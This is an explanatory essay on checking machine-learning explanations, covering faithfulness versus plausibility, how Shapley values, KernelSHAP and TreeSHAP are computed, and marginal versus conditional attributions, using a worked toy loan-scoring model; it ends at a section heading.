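# Checking model explanations with Shapley values, partial dependence plots and attribution distributions

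## What is a user checking when they check an explanation?

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer works out from past cases and applies to new ones. For example, it might take in facts about a loan applicant or a patient and return a prediction. Some models are short enough to read. A small decision tree is a few if-then steps that anyone can follow from the facts to the prediction. Others combine thousands or even billions of fitted numbers, and nobody learns much by looking at those. *Post-hoc explanations* are descriptions of such a model's behaviour that a separate method computes after training. Many of these methods don't look inside the model. They change its inputs, record how the output changes, and summarise the results in a form a person can inspect.

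The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The two most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs (72%), and SHAP, a family of methods and a Python package that split a prediction among its inputs (64%). Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the technology they had.

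*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for financial regulators, distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general, from local ones, which identify the inputs behind a single output. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while someone whose loan application was rejected needs a local one.

A *feature* is one input variable of the model, such as income or age. An *attribution* is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction, relative to a reference prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average patient's risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. The attributions might be +2 percentage points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication, which add up to the 5-point difference.

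*Background data* are the rows (sometimes a single baseline row) that supply values for the features a method treats as unknown, so they determine the reference prediction. Changing them can change the attributions even when the model and the patient stay the same. In *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, Google Cloud warns users of its explanation service about this and advises them to choose a baseline that suits their question.

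An explanation usually gives the user three things to check. Amazon Web Services' *Analysis Results* describes a typical set, produced by SageMaker Clarify, a service now open only to existing customers. The first is a table of attributions, with one row per case and one column per feature. The second is a global ranking of features, shown as a bar chart, which pools each feature's attributions over the whole dataset. The third is a set of curves, one per feature, which plot the model's average prediction as that feature takes each of its values in turn.

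### A model small enough to read

With a real black box nobody can hold the explanation up against the model and compare the two by eye. A toy model makes that possible. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features, each coded +1 for yes and −1 for no: steady income (x1), large loan (x2) and collateral offered (x3). The features are independent and each value is equally likely, so the eight possible kinds of applicant turn up equally often. The score is

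score = 50 + 10·x1 + 20·x2·x3

and a higher score is better for the applicant. These are all the scores the model can give:

| Application | Steady income | No steady income |
|---|---|---|
| Large loan, collateral | 80 | 60 |
| Large loan, no collateral | 40 | 20 |
| Small loan, collateral | 40 | 20 |
| Small loan, no collateral | 80 | 60 |

Having a steady income adds 20 points to the score compared with not having one, whatever else is on the form. The effect of collateral is harder to describe because it depends on the size of the loan. Offering collateral raises the score by 40 points on a large loan but lowers it by 40 points on a small one. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Likewise, asking for a large loan helps an applicant who has collateral and hurts one who doesn't.

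In the third row of the table, an applicant who offers collateral on a small loan scores worse than one who offers none, a result many loan officers would question. Perhaps the lender's staff used to ask for collateral on small loans only when they already had doubts about the applicant, and the model picked up that pattern from the records. The result may also be a fluke of the data. The formula shows what the model computes, but not which of these causes is the real one. An explanation saying that collateral always helps would therefore be wrong about the model, even though people would accept it more easily than one that correctly reports the penalty.

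### Three questions that run together

A user who checks a table of attributions may be asking any of three questions: whether the explanation matches the model, whether the model's predictions match outcomes, and whether the pattern holds in the world. In a loan model, the second question could be whether applicants with a score of 80 repay more often than applicants with a score of 20. The third could be whether collateral on a small loan is related to default.

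Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate these questions by describing a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the phenomenon. Each link has its own test. A user can check the explanation against the model without knowing who repaid, and can check the model against repayment records without an explanation. The third question is how the outcomes come about, and Oh and Jin argue that neither test answers it.

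In an example from medicine, the last two questions have different answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a model of patients' risk of complications which learned that people with asthma were at lower risk. The model did not account for the aggressive care that these patients typically receive. The association can be real in such records, and a model that uses it may predict well as long as the care continues. A faithful explanation would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A doctor who concluded from this that asthma itself lowers risk, and sent these patients home, would withdraw the treatment that had kept their risk down.

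Oh and Jin argue that better models and explanations can't close the gap. Suppose two models give the same output for every possible input and both agree with the phenomenon everywhere, but only one arrives at its outputs the way the phenomenon does. A test against outcomes can't separate them, because their outputs are identical. A test of faithfulness can't either, because each explanation may be a perfectly accurate description of its own model. Someone who has only one of the models therefore can't tell from these tests whether it works the way the phenomenon does.

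Designers can build causal knowledge into a model so that only the right structure is possible. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but the explanation then only repeats what the designers put in. They conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can supply hypotheses about the world, provided outside evidence supports them, but can't establish those hypotheses by itself. That seems right. Google Cloud similarly warns that a strong attribution shows that the model uses a feature, not that the feature has a real relationship with the outcome. The same page adds that users can't determine from attributions alone whether a model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality.

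The third question matters more for some jobs than for others. A scientist who wants to learn about a disease has to ask it, but the lender may not need to when it writes to a rejected applicant. In the United States, a creditor who rejects an applicant must send a notice with the principal reasons. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) read both the regulation and its purpose as requiring that those reasons accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. By that standard, a notice to somebody who offered collateral on a small loan should state the odd penalty, even though it may well embarrass the lender, because a more sensible-sounding reason would be false.

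### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Faithfulness*, which some writers call "correctness" or "fidelity", is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. *Plausibility* is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many researchers conflated the two and insisted on keeping them separate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a faithful attribution as one that shows what the model does with an input, rather than what a human would do with it.

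Oh and Jin retell a case that shows what goes wrong when a user judges one by the other. In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. The researchers then mapped the regions that drove the predictions. Some of the highlighted regions had nothing to do with disease, including the image edges and the laterality markers (small labels that show which side of the body is which).

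The explanation looks broken to a radiologist because it faithfully shows that a bad model relies on a marker in the X-ray. When the researchers swapped the marker between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, and the markers revealed the source. At new hospitals, where the source no longer matched the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

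If the software had instead highlighted the lungs for the same networks, the radiologist would have accepted the explanation and the fault would have remained. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) gives a similar everyday example, in which a model classifies a photograph of a cat next to a litter box. A post-hoc explanation may highlight the cat even though the model relied on the litter box.

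An explanation can give readers a wrong idea of what a model uses, and this may have happened with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to explain the score. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the variables in such data are correlated, so a stand-in model can depend on race where the original depends on other things. The paper also objects that anyone who adds an explanation to a black box has two models to troubleshoot. This objection fits stand-in models best, since a table of attributions isn't a second predictor, but the table can also be wrong.

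In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe what a user can infer from an explanation's appearance alone. Their example is a model that labels a picture "bird", with two different heatmaps of the regions that mattered. If the heatmap looks right, the model and the explanation may both be sound, or both may have failed. If it looks wrong, one of them has failed and the user can't tell which. This scheme is slightly too simple, because a faulty explanation of a flawed model can also look wrong. A user who judges by appearance is assessing the model and the explanation together, and may distrust a good model or, worse, trust a flawed one.

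A user can also misread an accurate explanation. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Do Explanations Fail?* that the harm tends to come from several overlapping failures, including technical limits and misinterpretation.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that even careful people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They are nearly as suspicious of testing whether people do better at a task once they have explanations. They imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random content words whenever the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights wouldn't show which words the classifier had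 used. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of this effect. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether to judge explanations by their plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues include it in their list of seven desirable properties because people accept and interpret an explanation more easily when it fits what they already know. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) recommends against using it to evaluate or tune explanation methods. The paper grants that plausible explanations can improve users' understanding of a decision and their trust in it, but argues that pursuing plausibility produces more misleading explanations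 and eventually reduces trust in the whole system. The case against plausibility looks stronger when the user wants to check a model, because a method tuned to look right would have highlighted the lungs. Implausible explanations can still show users what to test. The odd X-ray maps gave the researchers a specific suspicion, which they could test by swapping the markers. Without such a test, implausibility is a poor reason to decide that the explanation is at fault.

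An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves things out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. That requires a measure, and Shanklin and colleagues show that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure gives an explanation a high score if the features it names are enough, by themselves, to preserve the prediction. Another gives it a high score if removing those features changes the prediction substantially. If two features carry the same information and the model can use either, an explanation that names only one of them does well on the first measure and badly on the second, because the model can still use the other feature. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the phrase "accurately describes the model" rather than to poor measurement. In their view,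 the phrase leaves open what exactly the explanation claims, and a measure has to specify it.

The loan model has a milder version of the problem. An explanation that reported only that a steady income is worth 20 points would be correct for every applicant, but it would leave out loan size and collateral, which together can move the score by 40. Dembinsky and colleagues count both correctness and completeness as parts of fidelity, so this explanation would lack full fidelity because it is incomplete.

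## How are Shapley values computed, and what do they guarantee?

SHAP is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit on any day depends on which employees come to work. Even if the company knows what it would earn with every possible set of employees, it still has to decide how much of the full profit each employee deserves.

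Shapley's method for dividing a company's profit among its employees is to imagine them arriving one by one and note how much the profit rises at each arrival. An employee's share is the average rise when they arrive, taken over all possible orders of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this share as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The company can't simply pay each employee what it would lose without them, because if two people do a job that neither can do alone, each could claim everything the job earns.

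In a model, the features take the place of the employees and the prediction takes the place of the profit. A feature "arrives" when the software reveals its value. The software also needs a *payoff function*, which gives a number for every set of revealed features, including sets that leave most features unknown. A common choice is to keep the applicant's own values for the revealed features, copy the others from each row of the background data in turn, and average the model's predictions. The Shapley value of feature i is then

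φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The symbol φᵢ (phi) is the attribution of feature i, and d is the number of features. S is a set of features that the software has already revealed, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sum (Σ) runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, including the empty set. The payoff v(S) is the average prediction with only the features in S revealed, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the payoff when feature i is revealed too. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Those features can come in |S|! orders, the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, and all the features in d! orders.

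### The loan applicant's attributions

The toy lender's score is 50 + 10·x1 + 20·x2·x3, for steady income (x1), large loan (x2) and collateral (x3). Take the eight kinds of applicant, all equally common, as the background data. Their average score is 50, which makes 50 the reference prediction. An applicant with a steady income, a large loan and collateral, or (+1, +1, +1), scores 80, so there are 30 points to divide. These are the payoffs:

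| Features revealed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Income | 60 |
| Loan size | 50 |
| Collateral | 50 |
| Income and loan size | 60 |
| Income and collateral | 60 |
| Loan size and collateral | 70 |
| All three | 80 |

Revealing collateral by itself leaves the average at 50, because its opposite effects on large and small loans cancel out while the loan size is unknown. What collateral adds therefore depends on when it arrives:

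| Order of arrival | Before collateral | After collateral | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, loan size, collateral | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Loan size, income, collateral | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Loan size, collateral, income | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Income, collateral, loan size | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Collateral, income, loan size | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Collateral, loan size, income | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The attribution of collateral is 10, the average of the six numbers in the last column. The formula gives the same answer with fewer terms because it groups orderings that have the same features before collateral: ⅓ × 0 for the empty set, ⅙ × 0 for income, ⅙ × 20 for loan size, and ⅓ × 20 for income and loan size together. Loan size also gets 10, since it adds 20 only when collateral comes before it. Income adds 10 in every ordering, so its attribution is 10. The three attributions add up to the 30 points.

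Another applicant has the same income and the same large loan but no collateral, or (+1, +1, −1). The score is 40, which is 10 below the reference. Income still adds 10. Whichever of the other two features is added later takes off 20, so the attributions are 10, −10 and −10. Both applicants asked for a large loan, but its attribution is 10 for the first applicant and −10 for the second. An attribution describes a feature's contribution to one prediction, given the other values in that row, so its sign can change from row to row even when the feature's value stays the same.

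Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction falls is much quicker, but it can assign the wrong credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with "1 OR 1", a logical expression that is true if at least one part is true. Hiding either part leaves the answer at 1, so the quick test gives both parts no credit. Shapley's average gives each part ⅛, which together account for the rise from a ¾ chance of a 1 with both parts hidden to a certain 1 with both known. In the loan example, the quick test gives too much credit. For the applicant who scores 80, hiding income lowers the score by 10 points, hiding loan size by 20 and hiding collateral by 20, which adds up to 50 points of credit for a 30-point difference.

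### What the axioms fix

Averaging over orderings is one way to divide a payoff. It is provably the only rule that satisfies all four conditions, or *axioms*, that Shapley thought a fair division should meet.

*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the whole payoff. For a model, this property is called additivity, and it means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference prediction. It holds because every ordering starts at the reference prediction and ends at the model's prediction, so its steps sum to the difference, and averaging over orderings keeps that sum the same. *Symmetry* requires equal attributions for two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them, as loan size and collateral do for the applicant who scores 80. The *dummy* axiom gives zero to a feature that never adds anything. If the lender also collected phone numbers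 but did not use them in the score, the phone number would get 0 with the payoffs used above.

The remaining axiom, *linearity*, requires a player's share in the sum of two games to equal the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Many writers call this axiom "additivity" too, which is confusing. If a lender added the scores of two models, each feature's attribution for the combined score would be the sum of its attributions in the two models, provided that both used the same background data.

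We can work out the loan attributions from the axioms without listing any orderings. The applicant's 30 points consist of 10 from the income term and 20 from the term that multiplies loan size by collateral. In the income term, the other two features are dummies, so income gets all 10. In the product term, income is the dummy, and loan size and collateral are symmetric, so they get 10 each. Linearity lets us add these results, so each feature gets 10 points in total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sketches a similar proof for the general case. Any payoff function is a sum of simple games, each of which pays a fixed amount once every member of a certain group is present. In a simple game, the axioms require an equal split within the group and nothing for anyone outside it. Linearity lets us add these splits to get the attributions for the original payoff function.

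The two 10s for loan size and collateral come from the symmetry axiom, which splits the pair's joint 20 points equally. Nothing in the model itself assigns half to each feature. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but "collateral: +10" does not mean that collateral is worth 10 points to this applicant, who would lose 40 points without it.

All four guarantees hold for the payoff function, which someone has to define by choosing what the prediction is when only some features are known. Chen and colleagues point out that every kind of Shapley explanation satisfies the axioms for its own payoff function, so the axioms can't be used to choose between them. The loan example uses *marginal* Shapley values, which fill in unknown features without regard to the known ones. *Conditional* Shapley values account for the dependence between known and unknown features. The two agree here only because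 the loan features are independent.

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, found that an axiom can lose its justification when researchers turn a problem into a game. They examined a popular measure of how much each entry in a database contributes to the answer to a query, with "true" counted as a payoff of 1 and "false" as 0. When they translated Shapley's four axioms back into statements about queries, only two described clearly desirable properties, and one made no sense. The proof of uniqueness was still correct, but it did not show that this measure was the only reasonable one.

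The payoff can also be something other than a prediction, such as the model's error. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a hospital model that predicted how long procedures would take, and divides its error among the features. The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap wasn't visible in the overall error, but the part attributed to one room's feature changed clearly. These attributions would also obey all four axioms, but they would explain the model's error rather than its prediction.

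### Too many subsets

The loan example needed eight payoffs, and each further feature doubles the number. A model with 20 features needs 1,048,576 payoffs, and one with 30 needs more than a billion. If every payoff is an average over 100 background rows, one explanation of a 20-feature model takes about 105 million predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

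No shortcut works for every model. The formula gives every subset of features some weight, and a black box may respond only to one particular combination of features, so skipping any subset can make the result wrong. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays efficient in every case as the number of features grows. Software therefore has to estimate the values or use the structure of a particular kind of model. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. With marginal payoffs, each attribution is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. For income in the loan model, that is 10 × (1 − 0) = 10.

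### Sampling the orderings

Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained predictions with Shapley values several years before SHAP existed. In 2009 they measured the effect of leaving out features by retraining the classifier on each subset of features. This required the original training data and learning algorithm, and the number of subsets grew exponentially with the number of features. Their 2010 method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

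*Permutation sampling* estimates a feature's attribution by averaging many draws. Each draw picks a random ordering of the features and a random background row, then builds two inputs. In both, the features before it in the ordering take the applicant's values and the features after it take the background row's values. The feature itself takes the applicant's value in one input and the background row's value in the other. The result of the draw is the difference between the model's predictions for the two inputs.

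Suppose the ordering is income, loan size, collateral, and the background row has "no" for all three. The two inputs for collateral are then the applicant with collateral, who scores 80, and the same applicant without it, who scores 40, so the draw is 40. If collateral had come first in the ordering, both inputs would have had no steady income and a small loan. Their scores are 20 with collateral and 60 without, so the draw would have been −40. A draw for collateral can only be −40, 0 or 40, but the average gets close to the correct answer of 10 as the draws accumulate.

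Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that, for a model that outputs probabilities, about 65,000 draws per feature would bring 99% of attributions within 0.01 of their true values even in the worst case, regardless of the number of features. In their tests, about 1,000 draws gave fairly small errors. The total work still grows with the number of features, and one explanation for a model with 279 features could take more than an hour on a laptop of the time. Commercial software also uses sampling. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* describes its "sampled Shapley" method as an approximation that considers different permutations of the features.

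Software can make better use of each ordering by also running it backwards. In the order income, loan size, collateral, the three features of the applicant who scores 80 add 10, 0 and 20. In the reverse order, income adds 10, loan size 20 and collateral 0. The averages are 10, 10 and 10, which are the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that any ordering and its reverse give exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. The SHAP manual had already stated this result, but they could find no earlier proof. The result requires exact payoffs, so each step has to average over all the background rows instead of drawing one.

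The guarantee no longer holds when there are interactions among three features. Mayer and Wüthrich constructed a five-feature example in which two features interact only with each other and the other three interact in a more complicated way. One ordering and its reverse gave exact attributions for the first two features, but for the other three gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34 instead of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. Both sets of three add up to 0.27 because additivity holds for each ordering separately, so a correct total does not show that the individual attributions are accurate.

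### KernelSHAP's regression

SHAP's precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), set out to extend the method of Štrumbelj and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee named SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's, all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature. They also proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions for explanations of this form. The first is additivity, which they call local accuracy. The second is that a missing feature gets no credit. The third, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, that feature's attribution must not fall. The proof builds on H. P. Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, which showed that a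 condition similar to consistency can replace both the linearity and dummy axioms. Lundberg and Lee's theorem applies to a given payoff function, so it doesn't make one SHAP table the only correct explanation of a prediction.

One of the six methods was LIME, which approximates a model around a single prediction with a simple linear model. Lundberg and Lee asked how such a regression would have to weight its data to produce Shapley values, and the answer became KernelSHAP. Give each feature a switch z that is 1 if the feature is revealed and 0 if not. KernelSHAP fits the payoffs with

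v(S) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

and forces the fit to be exact when all the switches are off and when all are on. It chooses the remaining numbers to make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The weight of a subset S is (d − 1) divided by the product of |S|, d − |S| and the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets count the most. With ten features, a subset with one feature gets 70 times the weight of a subset with five.

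With three features, the six subsets between "none" and "all" have equal weights. The best fit for the applicant who scores 80 starts at 50 and adds 10 for each feature revealed. It describes the payoffs poorly and is wrong by 10 points for four of the six subsets. For example, it predicts 60 with only collateral revealed, when the payoff is 50. Its coefficients are still the exact Shapley values. A linear formula can't reproduce an interaction, but these weights make it divide the interaction the way Shapley's formula does.

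KernelSHAP is exact if it uses every subset of the features. With many features it uses a random sample of subsets, so the result is an estimate. Mayer and Wüthrich compared it with permutation sampling on a ten-feature example, pairing every sample with its opposite in both methods. For the same number of samples, permutation sampling had clearly smaller errors. But a pair of orderings took 20 payoff calculations and a pair of subsets took only two, and after adjusting for this they preferred KernelSHAP. They conclude that neither is better in general. *PolySHAP* (2026) cites a recent benchmark in which both were among the most accurate estimators, along with two newer regression methods. It also proves that paired KernelSHAP gives the same answer as a regression that includes a term for every pair of features, which explains why pairing helps so much.

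KernelSHAP usually computes something different from the SHAP values that Lundberg and Lee defined. They defined SHAP values with conditional payoffs, which are hard to estimate, and simplified the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists KernelSHAP as a method that is meant to compute conditional payoffs but approximates marginal ones. Using more samples reduces the random error but does not remove this difference.

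### TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, which add up or average the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. TreeSHAP can calculate Shapley values for these models without sampling. Each tree applies a series of tests to the features and ends in a leaf that holds a number. To find a payoff, TreeSHAP follows the applicant's branch when a test uses a revealed feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

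A leaf's total weight is therefore a product with one factor for each feature on the path to it, and each factor depends only on whether that feature is revealed. This lets the algorithm handle many subsets together instead of listing them, and it can ignore features that aren't on the path. Linearity also lets it compute Shapley values for each tree separately and add up the results. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) starts from a direct method whose running time per leaf grows as 2 to the power of the number of features. TreeSHAP's running time per leaf grows with the square of the tree's depth. For 30 features and a depth of six, that replaces a factor of about a billion with a factor of 36.

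The result is exact, apart from rounding, but the payoffs it uses depend on how the tree is arranged. For example, suppose a rule gives 100 points to applicants who have both a steady income and savings, and 0 to everyone else. Among 100 training rows, 45 have both, 45 have neither, 5 have only the income and 5 have only the savings. A tree that splits on income first and one that splits on savings first give every possible applicant the same score. But for an applicant with both, this version of TreeSHAP attributes 47.5 points to income and 7.5 to savings in the first tree, and the reverse in the second.

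Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge this inconsistency in what they call path-dependent SHAP, and say this version is still the most widely used because it is fast. Their new algorithm replaces the older one in XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, and the shap package calls XGBoost's code when it explains an XGBoost model this way. In tests on ordinary processors, the new algorithm ran 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as the older one, with smaller rounding errors. It computes the same path-dependent values, so the values for the two trees would still differ.

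The alternative is to average over an explicit set of background rows, as in the loan example. With the 100 training rows as background, income and savings get 27.5 points each, whichever feature the tree splits on first. This version is exact for the rows it uses, but it takes more computation. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the shap package limits it to 100 background rows. The mathematics doesn't require this limit. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes algorithms whose computation grows with the number of background rows plus the number of rows to explain, so a larger background adds comparatively little. Either version may appear as "TreeSHAP" on a report, so users need to know which one produced the values.

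### What the background data ask

An attribution explains why an applicant's score differs from the average score in the background data, so it depends on which applicants that data includes. The loan attributions of 10, 10 and 10 compare the applicant with all kinds of applicant. Suppose the lender instead uses only the four kinds who also asked for a large loan. Their average score is also 50, and the applicant still scores 80, but collateral now gets 20 points instead of 10, and loan size gets 0. Everyone in the comparison has a large loan, so loan size can't explain why this applicant scored higher. Both sets of attributions are correct, and additivity holds in both.

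Chen and colleagues give a medical example of this choice. With older men as the background, the attributions explain why one older man's risk of death differs from that of other older men. With the whole population as the background, age and sex would probably receive much of the attribution. Either comparison could be useful to someone deciding what to tell a patient, as long as the table is labeled with the background used.

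A single baseline row is simpler, but the choice can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for each. If the data record men as 0 and women as 1, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the codes are swapped, the equivalent model makes the same prediction for him, but his gender gets an attribution of −10. Using the average row as the baseline removes this problem for linear models, but that row may be half male and half female, with a height and weight that match no real person. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues prefer many background rows. A large set can be sampled from the data at random. For a small set, they suggest grouping similar rows first so that the selection covers the data better.

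In the loan model, suppose the baseline is one applicant with no steady income, a small loan and no collateral, who scores 60. Against this baseline, the applicant who scores 80 gets 20 points for income and 0 each for loan size and collateral. If the loan size changes first, the score falls by 40, and adding collateral then raises it by 40. In the opposite order, adding collateral lowers the score by 40 and changing the loan size raises it by 40, so each feature's average is zero. These attributions are exact and satisfy every axiom, even though changing either loan size or collateral alone would lower the applicant's score from 80 to 40.

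## Why can a correctly computed Shapley value still mislead?

The toy lender's features were independent, so marginal and conditional payoffs gave the same attributions. In real data, features usually depend on one another, and the two versions can then disagree about even a very simple model. Suppose another lender uses the score

score = 50 + 10·x1

where x1 is steady income, again +1 for yes and −1 for no. The form also asks whether the applicant has savings (x2), but the score ignores the answer. Half the applicants have a steady income, half have savings, and the two answers match in 90% of rows. An applicant with both scores 60, so there are 10 points to divide.

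The two versions differ only when savings are known and income isn't. The marginal payoff uses income values from all the background rows, where yes and no are equally common, so it stays at 50. The conditional payoff uses income values only from applicants who also have savings. Of these, 90% score 60 and 10% score 40, so the payoff is 58.

| Features revealed | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
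|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Income | 60 | 60 |
| Savings | 50 | 58 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

With marginal payoffs, income gets 10 and savings get 0. With conditional payoffs, savings add 8 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so they get the average, 4. Income adds 10 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it gets 6. The two values sum to 10 with either payoff.

An applicant with a steady income but no savings also scores 60. The marginal attributions are still 10 for income and 0 for savings, but the conditional ones are now 14 and −4. If the applicant opened a savings account because of the −4, the score would still be 60.

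### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Giving points to savings doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never changes the payoff. The axioms apply only to the payoffs, and the conditional payoff changes when savings become known. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) describe a similar case where an unused feature always equals the used one. They object that what matters to a user is whether the model depends on the feature.

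Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real circumstances from the entries that go into the model. Income and savings may affect each other in life, but only the entries cause the model's output. To measure the effect of one entry, a user should therefore set it and let the others keep their usual distribution. This gives the marginal payoff and requires no knowledge of how the real features influence one another. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have used marginal payoffs in their theory, as they did in their software, instead of conditional ones.

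By contrast, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warns that assuming features are independent "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and extends KernelSHAP to handle dependent features.

Both groups report that their preferred version is more accurate, but they measure accuracy against different answers, so neither comparison can settle which version people should want. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and treated a formula that gives the marginal Shapley value as the correct attribution, which strongly favored the marginal version. Aas and colleagues measured how close an estimate comes to the "true" Shapley values, by which they mean the conditional ones.

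A more substantial objection to marginal payoffs is that they use predictions for combinations of values that rarely or never occur, as partial dependence plots do. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas and colleagues think this makes the attributions of highly correlated features implausibly large. Conditional values avoid such combinations. Suppose income and savings always matched. The lender could then replace 50 + 10·x1 with 50 + 10·x2 without changing any real applicant's score. For an applicant with both, the marginal attributions would change from 10 and 0 to 0 and 10. The conditional attributions would be 5 and 5 under either formula, because they depend only on predictions for kinds of applicant that exist.

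Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and give an example of each use.

Their first example is a model of loan defaults, trained on data from a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is roughly what we should expect, because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear on the scale they used, so moving a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal attribution. The test still shows how much less a rejected applicant would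 reduce their predicted risk by following the conditional ranking, which may put features near the top that the model doesn't use.

In the second example, the user wants to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. But marginal values did about as well when used with a different kind of linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

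Conditional attributions also depend on which unused features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. When they included body mass index, which the model did not use, in the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other features received less. This could help detect whether a model is using other features as a stand-in for one that the developers removed, such as race. Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

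An attribution can be true to the data without being causal. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) describes a feature that results from the outcome, as a prescription may result from a diagnosis. Such a feature can receive a nonzero Shapley value even though changing it wouldn't change the outcome.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use marginal or conditional Shapley values as ongoing. Marginal values seem the better choice for checking an explanation against a model, because a nonzero marginal value, if exact, shows that the model uses the feature. Even an exact conditional value can be nonzero for a feature the model doesn't use.

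### A zero for the feature that decides the prediction

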